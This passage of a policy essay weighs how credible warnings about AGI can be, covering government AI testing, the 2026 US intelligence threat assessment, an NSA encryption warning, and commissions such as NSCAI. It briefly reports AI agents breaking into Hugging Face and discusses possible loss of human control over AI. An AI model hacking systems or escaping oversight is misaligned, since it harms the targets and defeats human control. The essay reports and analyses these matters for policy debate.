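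Some critics think former lab employees will go easy on their old employers, while others think they will exaggerate the danger to justify regulation. The administration's dislike of Anthropic was reportedly one reason for removing Burns, though he had left the company. Because listeners don't know which way to correct for the bias, tests that outsiders can rerun, such as ExploitBench, are even more useful.

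CAISI's defenders overstate their case slightly when they reply that nobody else can do the work. Private evaluators such as METR, which investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, sometimes get access that the public doesn't have. But they also get it by invitation, and they can't test a model in a classified setting unless the government lets them in. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) complained in September that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors that the companies select. That overlooks the British institute, but it fits most of what the public gets to see. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund outside evaluators, so that a company would no longer choose and pay its own examiner.

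The objection about access is much weaker for open-weight models. CAISI needed nobody's permission to study GLM-5.2 once Z.ai had released it, and any university with enough computers can repeat the tests. Kimi K3 was harder to test because the testers worked on it before its weights came out, and they had to leave out some tests as a result. The government is therefore most independent when it tests models that anyone can download, which are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. It depends most on a company's cooperation for new, closed American models, which are the ones AGI warnings are usually about.

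The Associated Press compared government testing of AI models to car safety testing. The US highway safety agency crashes cars into walls and measures what happens to the dummies. Its engineers may well have worked for carmakers, but few people worry about it, because the agency doesn't need a manufacturer's permission to crash a car and it publishes the results. CAISI has neither advantage with the most advanced American models. Congress could provide both by requiring companies to submit these models for testing and setting a deadline for publishing a summary of each result, without details that would help an attacker. The testers would still be former employees of AI companies, but a company could no longer punish them by withholding its next model, and the White House would find it harder to suppress their findings.

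OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This proves little about whether the company expects gentle treatment or has nothing to hide, since it can still choose what the inspectors see. Support for mandatory tests with published results would be more convincing, because the company would be giving up control over the evidence.

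## Relying on intelligence assessments

When a test result is secret, an official may still be able to cite the judgement of the intelligence agencies. These agencies look well protected against the usual charges of capture. Most of their analysts are career employees paid by taxpayers, and they have no AI product to sell and work under written rules about evidence. But the agencies exist mainly to study foreigners, and AGI warnings are mostly about American models.

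### From an analyst's desk to a hearing

Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current form dates from 2015, sets the rules for US intelligence analysts. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, after the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Analysts must be objective, set aside political considerations and use every available source. They must also describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and point out when a judgement has changed.

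The directive also gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for likelihood.

| Wording | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts report their confidence in a judgement separately from how likely they think it is, and that confidence depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst might think it likely that a Chinese company will finish a huge data centre within a year, but have low confidence because only one informant has described the plans.

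The standard terms for probability in intelligence assessments can make a serious risk of disaster sound small. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" would be described as "unlikely". A senator might find that word reassuring, even though no one would open a bridge with a 25% chance of collapse. An intelligence warning about AGI would need to include the number as well as the word.

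An analyst's draft goes to supervisors and then to analysts at other agencies, who can object or record a dissent. For the Annual Threat Assessment, which the law requires, the office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) combines judgements from across the agencies into one report. The director then summarises the public version in an opening statement to each intelligence committee. An official who quotes the director is therefore quoting a summary of an already condensed report, without most of the original detail about sources and confidence.

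Coordination among agencies can catch one analyst's mistake or one agency's bias, but agencies that have all read the same reports are not independent sources.

### What the director told Congress in March 2026

Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate on 18 March and to the House the next day. Gabbard (2026) told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that AI was "rapidly advancing and changing the threat landscape" and that China was the most capable competitor in the field. She said it would be critical for humans to stay in control of AI and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

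Gabbard's remark about human control was as close as she came to an AGI warning. She did not mention AGI, say when it might arrive or explain what such machines might do. The remark is a recommendation, not an estimate, and "may" is not one of the directive's likelihood terms. She introduced many of her other points with "the IC assesses", meaning the intelligence community, but not this one. But she said at the start that the whole briefing represented the community's assessment and not her own opinions, so an official can fairly attribute the remark to the agencies. Calling it a finding that AI is likely to escape control would be an exaggeration.

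Gabbard's wording changed slightly between the prepared text, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), and the two hearings. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026) contains the House version.

| Subject | Prepared text | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| China as most capable competitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China aims to lead in AI by 2030 | Yes | No | Yes |
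| Humans must stay in control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wide adoption of AI | "Poses risks" | "Poses serious risks" | "Poses serious risks" |
| AGI | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Gabbard's clearest forecast about AI was that it would "likely" accelerate threats in cyberspace, which means a 55–80% chance if she was using the directive's scale. Her example was an extortion campaign in August 2025 against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. It closely matches a case Anthropic published that month, in which a criminal used its Claude Code tool against at least 17 organisations. If it was the same case, her main example of AI misuse came from an AI company, and listeners could not have known this because she named neither the company nor the tool.

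The example also changed as others repeated it. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described the campaign as "China-run", but Gabbard had said only "cyber actors". An official who cites the hearing should check the transcript.

### How the 2026 edition differed from 2025

The 2026 assessment gave AI much more prominence than the previous edition. One of its three broad parts covers technological challenges, chiefly AI and quantum computing, according to Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, saw a shift towards treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power.

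Defense One compared the 2025 and 2026 assessments. In 2025 the agencies noted Russian deepfakes but focused more on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones. They also described a Chinese strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, so Gabbard's 2030 claim was a year old. The 2026 edition called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century". It said armies had used AI in recent wars to influence targeting and speed up decisions, "marking a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare", and warned about the risks of autonomy.

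Intelligence assessments help an official who wants to argue that AI is a serious matter of national security, because the agencies now plainly agree. They help much less with AGI, because the concerns about targeting, cyberattacks and Chinese competition would all make sense even if AGI never arrived. Those concerns are also at least as useful to someone who wants to race China as to someone who wants to slow down. Legislators had already discussed AGI openly at a House hearing on China in June 2025, so the idea was known in Washington.

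### What political leaders leave out

Gabbard told both committees that the assessment followed the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. The analysts may have reached every judgement independently, but the president's strategy determined which subjects came first. The foreword, which Wang quotes, also advised caution about "thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us".

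In a midterm election year, the assessment left out foreign threats to American elections for the first time in nearly a decade. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Gabbard whether she meant there was no such threat. She answered that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence that showed one. Defense One also found no meaningful discussion of AI's role in election interference or disinformation, although intelligence leaders had talked about it at length in 2024. In the meantime, the administration and its party had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation.

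Gabbard's testimony on Iran showed how a judgement can change between an official's prepared text and her spoken remarks. Her prepared text said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment programme since American bombing in 2025. This was awkward for the administration, which had gone to war with Iran less than three weeks earlier, partly over its nuclear programme. She instead told senators that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure. When Warner asked about the difference, she said that time was running long, and he accused her of omitting "the parts that contradict the president".

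Lack of time is a poor explanation, because Gabbard replaced the passage rather than just cutting it. It more plausibly explains why she dropped the claim about China and 2030 in the Senate but restored it in the House a day later.

Some omissions have more ordinary explanations. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, complained that the agencies had hedged on specific foreign cyber operations then under way. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* replied that a public report drawn from large volumes of classified material can't include much detail, and that some restraint is welcome when leaks are common. This is a good defence of leaving out the name of a hacked network, but a weaker defence of leaving out a whole subject that earlier editions covered publicly.

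ODNI also changed how it introduces the report online. On the page for the *2025 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), it promised "nuanced, independent, and unvarnished intelligence". It now promises "timely, actionable intelligence" to the president, his cabinet and others on the page for the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). This is weak evidence of political pressure, since Gabbard still ended her statements by promising "unbiased" intelligence.

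Gabbard's silence about AGI is hard to interpret. The agencies may have seen little evidence about AGI or thought the subject belonged in a classified annex, or their superiors may have preferred other subjects. Sceptics therefore can't fairly cite the public assessment as proof that the agencies are unworried. An official who hints that the classified version is alarming is asking listeners for blind trust.

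### Chinese companies and copied models

Intelligence agencies are good at discovering what foreign organisations want to hide. They can intercept messages, recruit informants and photograph construction sites. These methods suit questions such as how many chips a Chinese company has smuggled. They are much less useful for learning what an unreleased American model can do, because American law limits spying on Americans, so the agencies depend on the developer for that information, as CAISI does.

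Even intelligence work on Chinese companies can depend on American ones. On 8 September 2026, The Next Web reported, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the same thing in February, and had also called it "industrial-scale".

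The agencies' support would add a lot to Anthropic's complaint if it came from their own spying. A lab's records can show that thousands of suspicious accounts asked its model millions of questions, but they are less likely to show who in China ordered the work and what the company did with the answers, which an intercepted message might reveal. But if the agencies mostly had the labs' records, they were repeating an interested party's claim in the advisory, and a listener who had already heard it from Anthropic would have little reason to change their mind.

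The labs also have an interest in how much copying matters. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, protecting the labs' models protects the American lead, but if distillation is only one factor, tighter protection may help the labs' sales more than national security. Chinese officials, who also have an interest in the question, reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

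The advisory could embarrass an official who uses it to warn about AGI. It supports the claim that American models are worth stealing, but it isn't evidence that they are dangerous, and the natural response to it is to guard the labs more closely rather than slow them down.

### The cryptography warning

The NSA had a more direct part in the December 2026 dispute over encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended reader can use it, and it protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so its staff are unusually well qualified to judge claims about encryption.

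The claim came from the labs. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. These private conversations began in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it.

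VandeHei was unsure whether every company had agreed. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cited two anonymous sources who said all three companies had paused. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had largely stopped in November.

On 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cyber director's office told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including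 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the call.

The joint statement on the NSA website credits recent advances in "Super Intelligence (SI)", which is the administration's name for AI. An official who quoted the phrase as evidence that AGI had arrived would mislead listeners, because it sounds as if machines have surpassed people.

Three government bodies and eight companies were behind the warning. Counting them as 11 independent sources would be a serious mistake, since the discoveries came from a few labs that were among the eight companies. The NSA could still add a great deal by checking the discoveries itself. A weakness in an encryption method is a mathematical fact, so a specialist with the details can check it without trusting the person who found it. If the agency's mathematicians did this, the government's warning deserves almost as much weight as a test result that outsiders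 have reproduced.

Outsiders couldn't rely on these assessments. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted that the government would not say which encryption methods were weak. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one brief statement without technical details. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. Their position is consistent with the warning, because the labs hadn't claimed to have cracked modern encryption either.

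Secrecy was more reasonable here than in many arguments about AI, because publishing an attack method before banks and governments had changed their systems could do enormous damage. But the public also had to accept a message that the government and the two companies had worked out together. In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had consulted closely with the government on "what to disclose and when".

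The companies' actions are better evidence than their assurances. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move is expensive and disruptive, and a company that had invented the danger for publicity would have little reason to make it. Pausing research that had impressed the world with their models was also a sacrifice. A critic could answer that the publicity was worth more than either sacrifice, but would then need to explain why the companies also restricted access to the findings.

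The NSA has interests too, even though it sells nothing. A code-breaking agency benefits from learning about a weakness before anyone else and from keeping rivals away from it. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering measures that would let it see significant findings first, require security clearances for sensitive work and limit what commercial AI users could do. These would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict many advanced encryption programs. Soghoian wrote that many cryptographers regard the agency as a malicious actor, though he also found it the most useful source of technical information that week.

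Sam Altman, whose company would have to follow such rules, said the government was right to decide how to handle this work. His agreement means that the NSA could no longer serve as an outside check on the labs in quite the same way, since both were now managing the same secret. It doesn't show that either the NSA or OpenAI had captured the other.

The warning caused bitcoin to fall sharply and led Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Investors reacted without knowing which methods were weak, so the fall is better evidence of alarm than of understanding. By Saturday the administration and the labs were trying to calm people down. A US official said that "bank accounts are not being drained", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

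Unreleased models had found weaknesses in mathematics that people had trusted for years, which is a striking research ability. But the episode doesn't settle whether such models can do most other mental work or would resist human control, so it doesn't fully support either the alarm about AGI or the reassurance.

### What senators can repeat after a closed briefing

Classified briefings let officials show legislators evidence that would be too dangerous to publish. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, arranged senators' first classified briefing devoted to AI, which took place on 11 July 2023. The briefers included Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary. The announced subject was not AGI but how the United States and its adversaries were using AI, including American uses for national security.

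Senators who leave such a briefing can tell the public that they are worried or reassured, but not exactly why. When Mitt Romney said he was frightened two months later, he was responding to public testimony, so anyone could read what the witnesses had said and look up who funded them. If a senator reports the same fright after a secret briefing, colleagues who missed it can't examine the evidence, so even a sincere claim may persuade only people who already trust that senator.

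A closed briefing can also help a sceptic. Before the Iraq war, the agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and published a shorter paper that left out important caveats and dissents. Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the classified version, saw how uncertain the agencies were, and voted against the war. He could not show the public the passages that had influenced him.

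There is little public record of later classified briefings to Congress on AGI itself. Legislators also can't count on getting a briefing when they want one. Warner complained in March 2026 that the agencies had ignored his committee's requests for briefings on foreign election interference, as Nextgov reported.

The executive branch has had much more regular private access to the labs. VandeHei described the NSA's examination of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. CAISI's testing has also moved towards classified settings. If these reviews did stop dangerous models, they would be some of the best evidence an official could offer, but the companies and the government have kept most of the reviews secret.

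The agencies could publish part of a judgement without exposing their methods. One sentence could state how likely a specific danger is, how confident the analysts are, and whether the main evidence came from an AI company. Senators could then repeat it in public, and next year's analysts would have to explain any change.

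## Appointing bipartisan commissions and expert panels

An official who can't publish the evidence for a warning, or who isn't qualified to judge it, can ask a group of outsiders to study the subject and write up their conclusions. The US government has set up more than 200 commissions since 1983, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Neither Congress nor the president has to follow a commission's advice.

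### Why agreement among opponents persuades

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which members of Congress, executive officials or both choose policy experts to give independent advice. If leaders of both parties pick the members, neither party can easily dismiss the result as the other's work. Conflict-of-interest rules require members to declare what they own and stay out of decisions that would enrich them. Open meetings and records let outsiders see who influenced the report. Officials can then cite the report instead of a company or their own opinion.

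A commission's warning is most persuasive when people who usually disagree both sign it. As an invented example, suppose a panel has two members, one inclined to worry about AGI and one sceptical. The worrier would sign an alarming finding 95% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. For the sceptic, the figures are 60% and 5%. If they judge independently, both would sign 57% of the time if the danger is real and 3% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 19, so a listener who thought the danger was 10% likely should now think it about 68% likely. Signatures from two worriers would raise the same listener's estimate only to about 22%.

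A sceptic's signature on a panel's finding is valuable only because the sceptic might have refused to sign. If the panel weakens the finding until the sceptic would sign it almost regardless of the evidence, listeners learn very little from the signature.

The other protections can fail too. A Republican and a Democrat may both run companies that sell cloud computing, so a panel split evenly between the parties can still favor one industry. Members can declare their investments on a form that the public never sees. A commission may open its meetings only after somebody sues. And an official can quote a long report to support a claim it barely examines. All of these problems arose with two American commissions that dealt with AI.

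### Which commissions lead to reform

Politicians often have other reasons for appointing a commission. Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* lists several that scholars have identified, including gaining political cover and defusing public pressure. Kitts's *Presidential Commissions and National Security* (2005) describes presidents using commissions to deflect criticism and keep control of policy, though some panels then produced damning reports.

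Tama (2011) argues in *The Impact of National Security Commissions* that commissions achieve more than their reputation suggests. He studied all 51 that reported on American national security between 1981 and 2006. To measure their influence, he checked whether the government had at least partly adopted each commission's main recommendations within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, mostly commissioners, their staff and government officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large).

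| Commission | Year of report | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | 2004 | 4.61 |
| Bremer Commission on terrorism | 2000 | 3.08 |
| Median of all 51 | | 2.95 |
| Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence | 1996 | 2.78 |
| Commission on women in the armed forces | 1992 | 1.33 |

Commissions had more influence when they followed a crisis, when the executive branch created them and when they had a narrow subject. It also helped if the members were unanimous and campaigned for their proposals afterwards. The 9/11 Commission ranked highest for influence even though Congress created it and gave it a broad subject.

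Tama also found that political credibility mattered more than specialist knowledge. On AGI, that would favour a panel of respected former senators over one of machine learning researchers. Appointing retired politicians may also ease the shortage of unaffiliated experts, since they are less likely to have worked for an AI lab. James Baker, a former secretary of state, told Tama that "has-beens" are useful on commissions because they have no political agenda. The panel would still need someone to explain the technology, and that person would probably have ties to a lab.

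Tama (2011) reports in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that more than two-thirds of the commissions were unanimous. He credits long private discussions, which sometimes made friends of political opponents, and self-interest, because commissioners know that a unanimous report will have more influence. That self-interest makes unanimity slightly weaker evidence of agreement, since a member who signs to protect the report's influence may still doubt its contents.

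The ratings deserve some caution. Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* that as few as two people rated some commissions, and the median was six. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, objected that the Bremer Commission outscored Aspin-Brown even though the government adopted none of Bremer's principal recommendations in the following year and a half. Johnson had worked for Aspin-Brown, so he was not a neutral judge, but the discrepancy is real. Tama also counted a recommendation as a success once the government adopted it, whether or not it worked. Another scholar, Amy Zegart, found that agencies had carried out little of the advice of intelligence commissions in the 1990s.

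One of Tama's cases is especially relevant to AGI. In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. The press and the new administration mostly ignored it. After the attacks of September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the two men to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal, which led to the Department of Homeland Security. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission, which is one person's opinion but plausible given the sequence of events. A panel that warns about AGI in a quiet year may likewise persuade nobody until there is a disaster, and its main achievement may be to have a plan ready.

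### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018. The secretaries of defense and commerce, along with the chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees, appointed its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

*Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), which presented the final report to two House subcommittees, describes the commissioners as "a diverse group". Their professions were diverse, but a list compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, includes the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the head of Google's cloud AI business and the director of Microsoft's research labs. All four companies had the government as a customer or potential customer.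 Another member, Jason Matheny, then ran the think tank CSET, which also gave the commission a link to Open Philanthropy. Critics of the labs and critics of the philanthropies could both have objected to the commission's membership.

The commission worked mostly in private for its first year. Between March 2019 and January 2020, it held five full meetings, all closed to the public, and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC asked for records and access in 2019, got neither, and sued that September. In December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act and had to release existing documents on request.

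The government then argued that a body covered by that law could not also be an advisory committee, which has to announce its meetings and open them to the public. McFadden disagreed, ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the commission had to obey both laws. The commission held public meetings after that and approved its final report at one of them on 1 March 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the two sides settled the rest of the case that July.

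The commission opened its meetings to the public too late to help its reputation much. People could watch the members approve the report, but not the early meetings where they had chosen their subjects and priorities.

The records also showed that Schmidt's ethics disclosure ran to 38 pages, when such forms usually have no more than a dozen (EPIC, 2021). That length can reflect honesty as well as wealth, but the public knew little about what he owned. In October 2022, after the commission had closed, CNBC and the technology site Protocol reported on his investments in AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the matter with the defense secretary.

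Warren (2022) wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI, while the commission urged the government to double its spending on AI research to $32 billion a year. Schmidt's venture capital firm had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million, and Duality Technologies, which won contracts from a Pentagon research agency while he was chair. He had also personally invested in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had disclosed that stake to the government, but its connection to his public role became known only later.

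The letter does not show that Schmidt broke a rule or changed the commission's advice to help a company. Warren relied on press reports and asked, among other things, whether Schmidt had received an ethics waiver and whether anyone had told him to sell the Beacon stake. The other 14 members approved the same report, and many people with no AI shares wanted more federal research. But the recommendation would probably have made him richer, so listeners couldn't treat it as a statement against his own interest. The commission could have avoided this argument by publishing a summary of every member's holdings on the first day.

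Another of Schmidt's investments doesn't fit this story. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that in 2019 his private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund. Quartz reported that the money went to a Chinese private equity group with Chinese AI companies in its portfolio. Schmidt was warning about China's AI at the time, so the watchdog's charge of hypocrisy is fair. But an investor in Chinese AI companies has less reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat, since an American crackdown would hurt those companies. The sum was also very small for someone as rich as him.

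Schmidt's later remarks made it harder to present the commission as a check on industry. In May 2023 he told NBC that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" and that he would prefer that the main companies reach an agreement rather than face early regulation, Fortune (2023) reported. The commission also had a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt co-founded it in 2021 and is still its chair and main funder, according to Fortune (2025). The project works on the same subject and has some of the commission's prestige, but members of Congress don't appoint its leaders.

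The commission's former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, said that 19 of its recommendations went into the defence policy act for 2021, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). They ranged from testing recruits' aptitude for computational thinking to funding AI research outside defence. One put the Pentagon's AI centre directly under the defence secretary, MeriTalk reported. Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, then got nearly a dozen more amendments into the House committee's next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. By comparison, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose members included serving legislators, got 25 of its proposals into a single defence act, according to Senator Angus King's office.

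NSCAI should have struggled by Tama's criteria, because it followed no crisis, Congress created it and its subject was enormous. But it was unanimous, and it worked hard at persuasion. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* described the commission's plan to spend half a year trying to get specific proposals into the next defence bill.

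The commission's advice was also easy to accept. Most of the advice known to have become law gave the Pentagon new offices, money or trained staff, which the Pentagon, its contractors and both parties could all welcome. EPIC had wanted Congress to set binding limits on the use of AI, but the commission proposed none. The commission's record therefore shows that a body with industry ties can get its advice enacted, but not that such a body could have persuaded Congress to restrain the industry, which many officials who warn about AGI want.

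The final report is still cited. A letter on military AI from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) listed it among the "foundational documents" on governing the technology. Warner, a Democrat, was criticising a Republican administration, and he could use a report that commissioners from both parties had approved five years earlier.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a permanent body that Congress set up in 2000. The Republican and Democratic leaders of each chamber appoint its 12 members in equal numbers. The first recommendation in its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission also proposed long-term government contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.

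Officials could easily quote the panel's endorsement of the idea that AGI is near and important. Newspapers repeated it, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that a "congressionally chartered panel" had made AGI its top priority.

The report offered little evidence for its recommendation. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the sections that recommended racing to build it. He found nothing in the report to support commissioner Jacob Helberg's statement to Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report's account of Chinese policy drew on plans such as a 2017 government document that aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, but its market targets looked like ordinary industrial ambition.

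Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". In a single sentence, it defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people in every area of thinking and as AI that beats the best human minds at every task, which are very different goals for a crash programme.

The mistakes about products are minor, but the missing evidence is a serious failure. Lovely was careful not to claim that China wasn't racing. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had said they wanted to build AGI. But a company's ambition doesn't show that the Chinese state has a secret programme, and such a programme would be the usual reason for starting an American one.

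Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts, as Martina and Tong (2024) noted when quoting him for Reuters. A government race to AGI might well bring Palantir more business. There is no sign that the company wrote the recommendation, and Helberg was one of 12 members. His tie to Palantir also can't explain why the others agreed. They may have found it easy to support a proposal that was tough on China, a stance popular in both parties. The panel was chosen to balance Democrats against Republicans, and no member had the role of questioning the race.

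Reuters put Helberg's tie beside the quotation, as the best disclosures do, but left the claim about China unchallenged. The disclosure showed readers why they might distrust him, but it would have been more useful to tell them that his own commission's report lacked evidence for the claim.

Congress did not create the programme. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt himself argued against it, in a paper with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale. They warned that an open American bid for control of superintelligence could provoke China to sabotage it. All three had ties of some kind, and Schmidt and Wang could have expected to gain from heavy government spending, so their opposition was more credible than their support would have been.

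Later measures only superficially resembled a Manhattan Project. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI, federal data and supercomputers to speed up scientific research. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House in January 2026 that it was the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo programme (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). There is no public evidence that the commission inspired it. Congress also told the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, one of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Helberg joined the Trump administration as a senior State Department official in 2025.

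### The International AI Safety Report

Scientists can settle what an official may safely claim. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 agreed to support an international review of the evidence on AI risks. Britain chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, to lead it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with about 100 contributors.

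Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel for the first edition. The members could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers made the final decisions. Including government nominees made it harder to dismiss the project as the work of friends with the same worries, and the writers' control prevented governments from deleting findings they disliked. The senior advisers also disagreed with one another. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a prominent critic of such predictions.

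The report lists its contributors' affiliations, which is useful, but readers would learn much more from a list of grants and shareholdings. Staff from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the first edition. Outsiders could reasonably suspect these reviewers of softening it, though the reviewers could also catch mistakes.

Bengio is the easier target. He had signed public statements about the risk of extinction before the first edition appeared. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, with money from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt's philanthropy, among others. A critic of philanthropic capture can therefore link the world's best-known scientific review of AI risk to Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND and the Horizon fellows. But the LawZero funding came after the first edition, and after Bengio had made his views public.

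The report dealt with AGI mainly by avoiding the term. It referred to "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, and described the disagreement about where it was heading. The first edition found broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control. For the next several years, some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The second edition described a similar range for progress up to 2030, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration.

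An official can accurately cite that passage to show that some serious scientists consider loss of control possible, but an opponent can also cite it to show that others consider it implausible. A description of disagreement does little to persuade a listener because, whether or not the danger is real, experts would probably disagree about it. Passages on narrower questions, such as what models can already do in biology or hacking, are more useful because the sceptics had to accept or reject specific evidence.

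The reports had little effect on the US government, the one that mattered most. Less than two weeks after the first edition came out, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States later declined to back the second edition, although it had taken part in the first. In both cases the administration objected to the subject rather than to a particular finding, so better conflict-of-interest rules would not have changed its position.

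### California's working group

In September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. He then asked three scholars to advise him on what to do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a leading AI researcher, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

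Newsom chose all three himself, so the group had no partisan balance. Its independence depended on the members' reputations and on working in the open. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited public comments and released the final version in June.

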